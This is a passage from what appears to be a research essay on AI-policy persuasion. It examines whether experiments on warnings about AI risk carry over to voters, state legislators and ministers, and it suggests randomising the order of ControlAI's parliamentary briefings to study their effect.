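These results apply mainly to warnings that reach officials through voters. Such warnings work only if voters care enough about AI to punish a politician over it. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans wanted stricter rules, but federal policy stayed largely voluntary. A likely reason, offered by Trippenbach and colleagues, is that insiders tend to decide issues the public cares little about. In their 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The NBC exit poll of November 2026 suggests that American voters may be starting to care more about AI.

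These results are a much weaker guide to how a minister responds to an expert in private. In most of the experiments, people read one short message from a stranger and saw no reply to it. A minister hears rival experts for months, has staff who check their claims, and has to defend a budget. Officials interviewed about catastrophic risk said they wanted specific proposals that fitted existing programmes, but no experiment on AI messages has tested the effect of such proposals.

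Experience probably matters more than rank. At Harvard, newcomers changed their minds but experts didn't, and the state legislators who responded most to emails came from states that had not yet dealt with AI. A newly appointed minister with no background in technology may therefore react somewhat like a member of the public, while a security adviser who has worked on China for twenty years probably won't.

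Researchers could learn more about legislators. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that Cornell University's ethics office approved in June 2026, plans to recruit 1,500 survey participants rather than officials. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, which shows that they will answer questions about AI. A group such as ControlAI, which briefs parliamentarians one at a time, could randomly choose whom to invite first, then compare how those invited earlier and later speak and vote.

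Nobody can do this with ministers, because a country has only one technology minister at a time.
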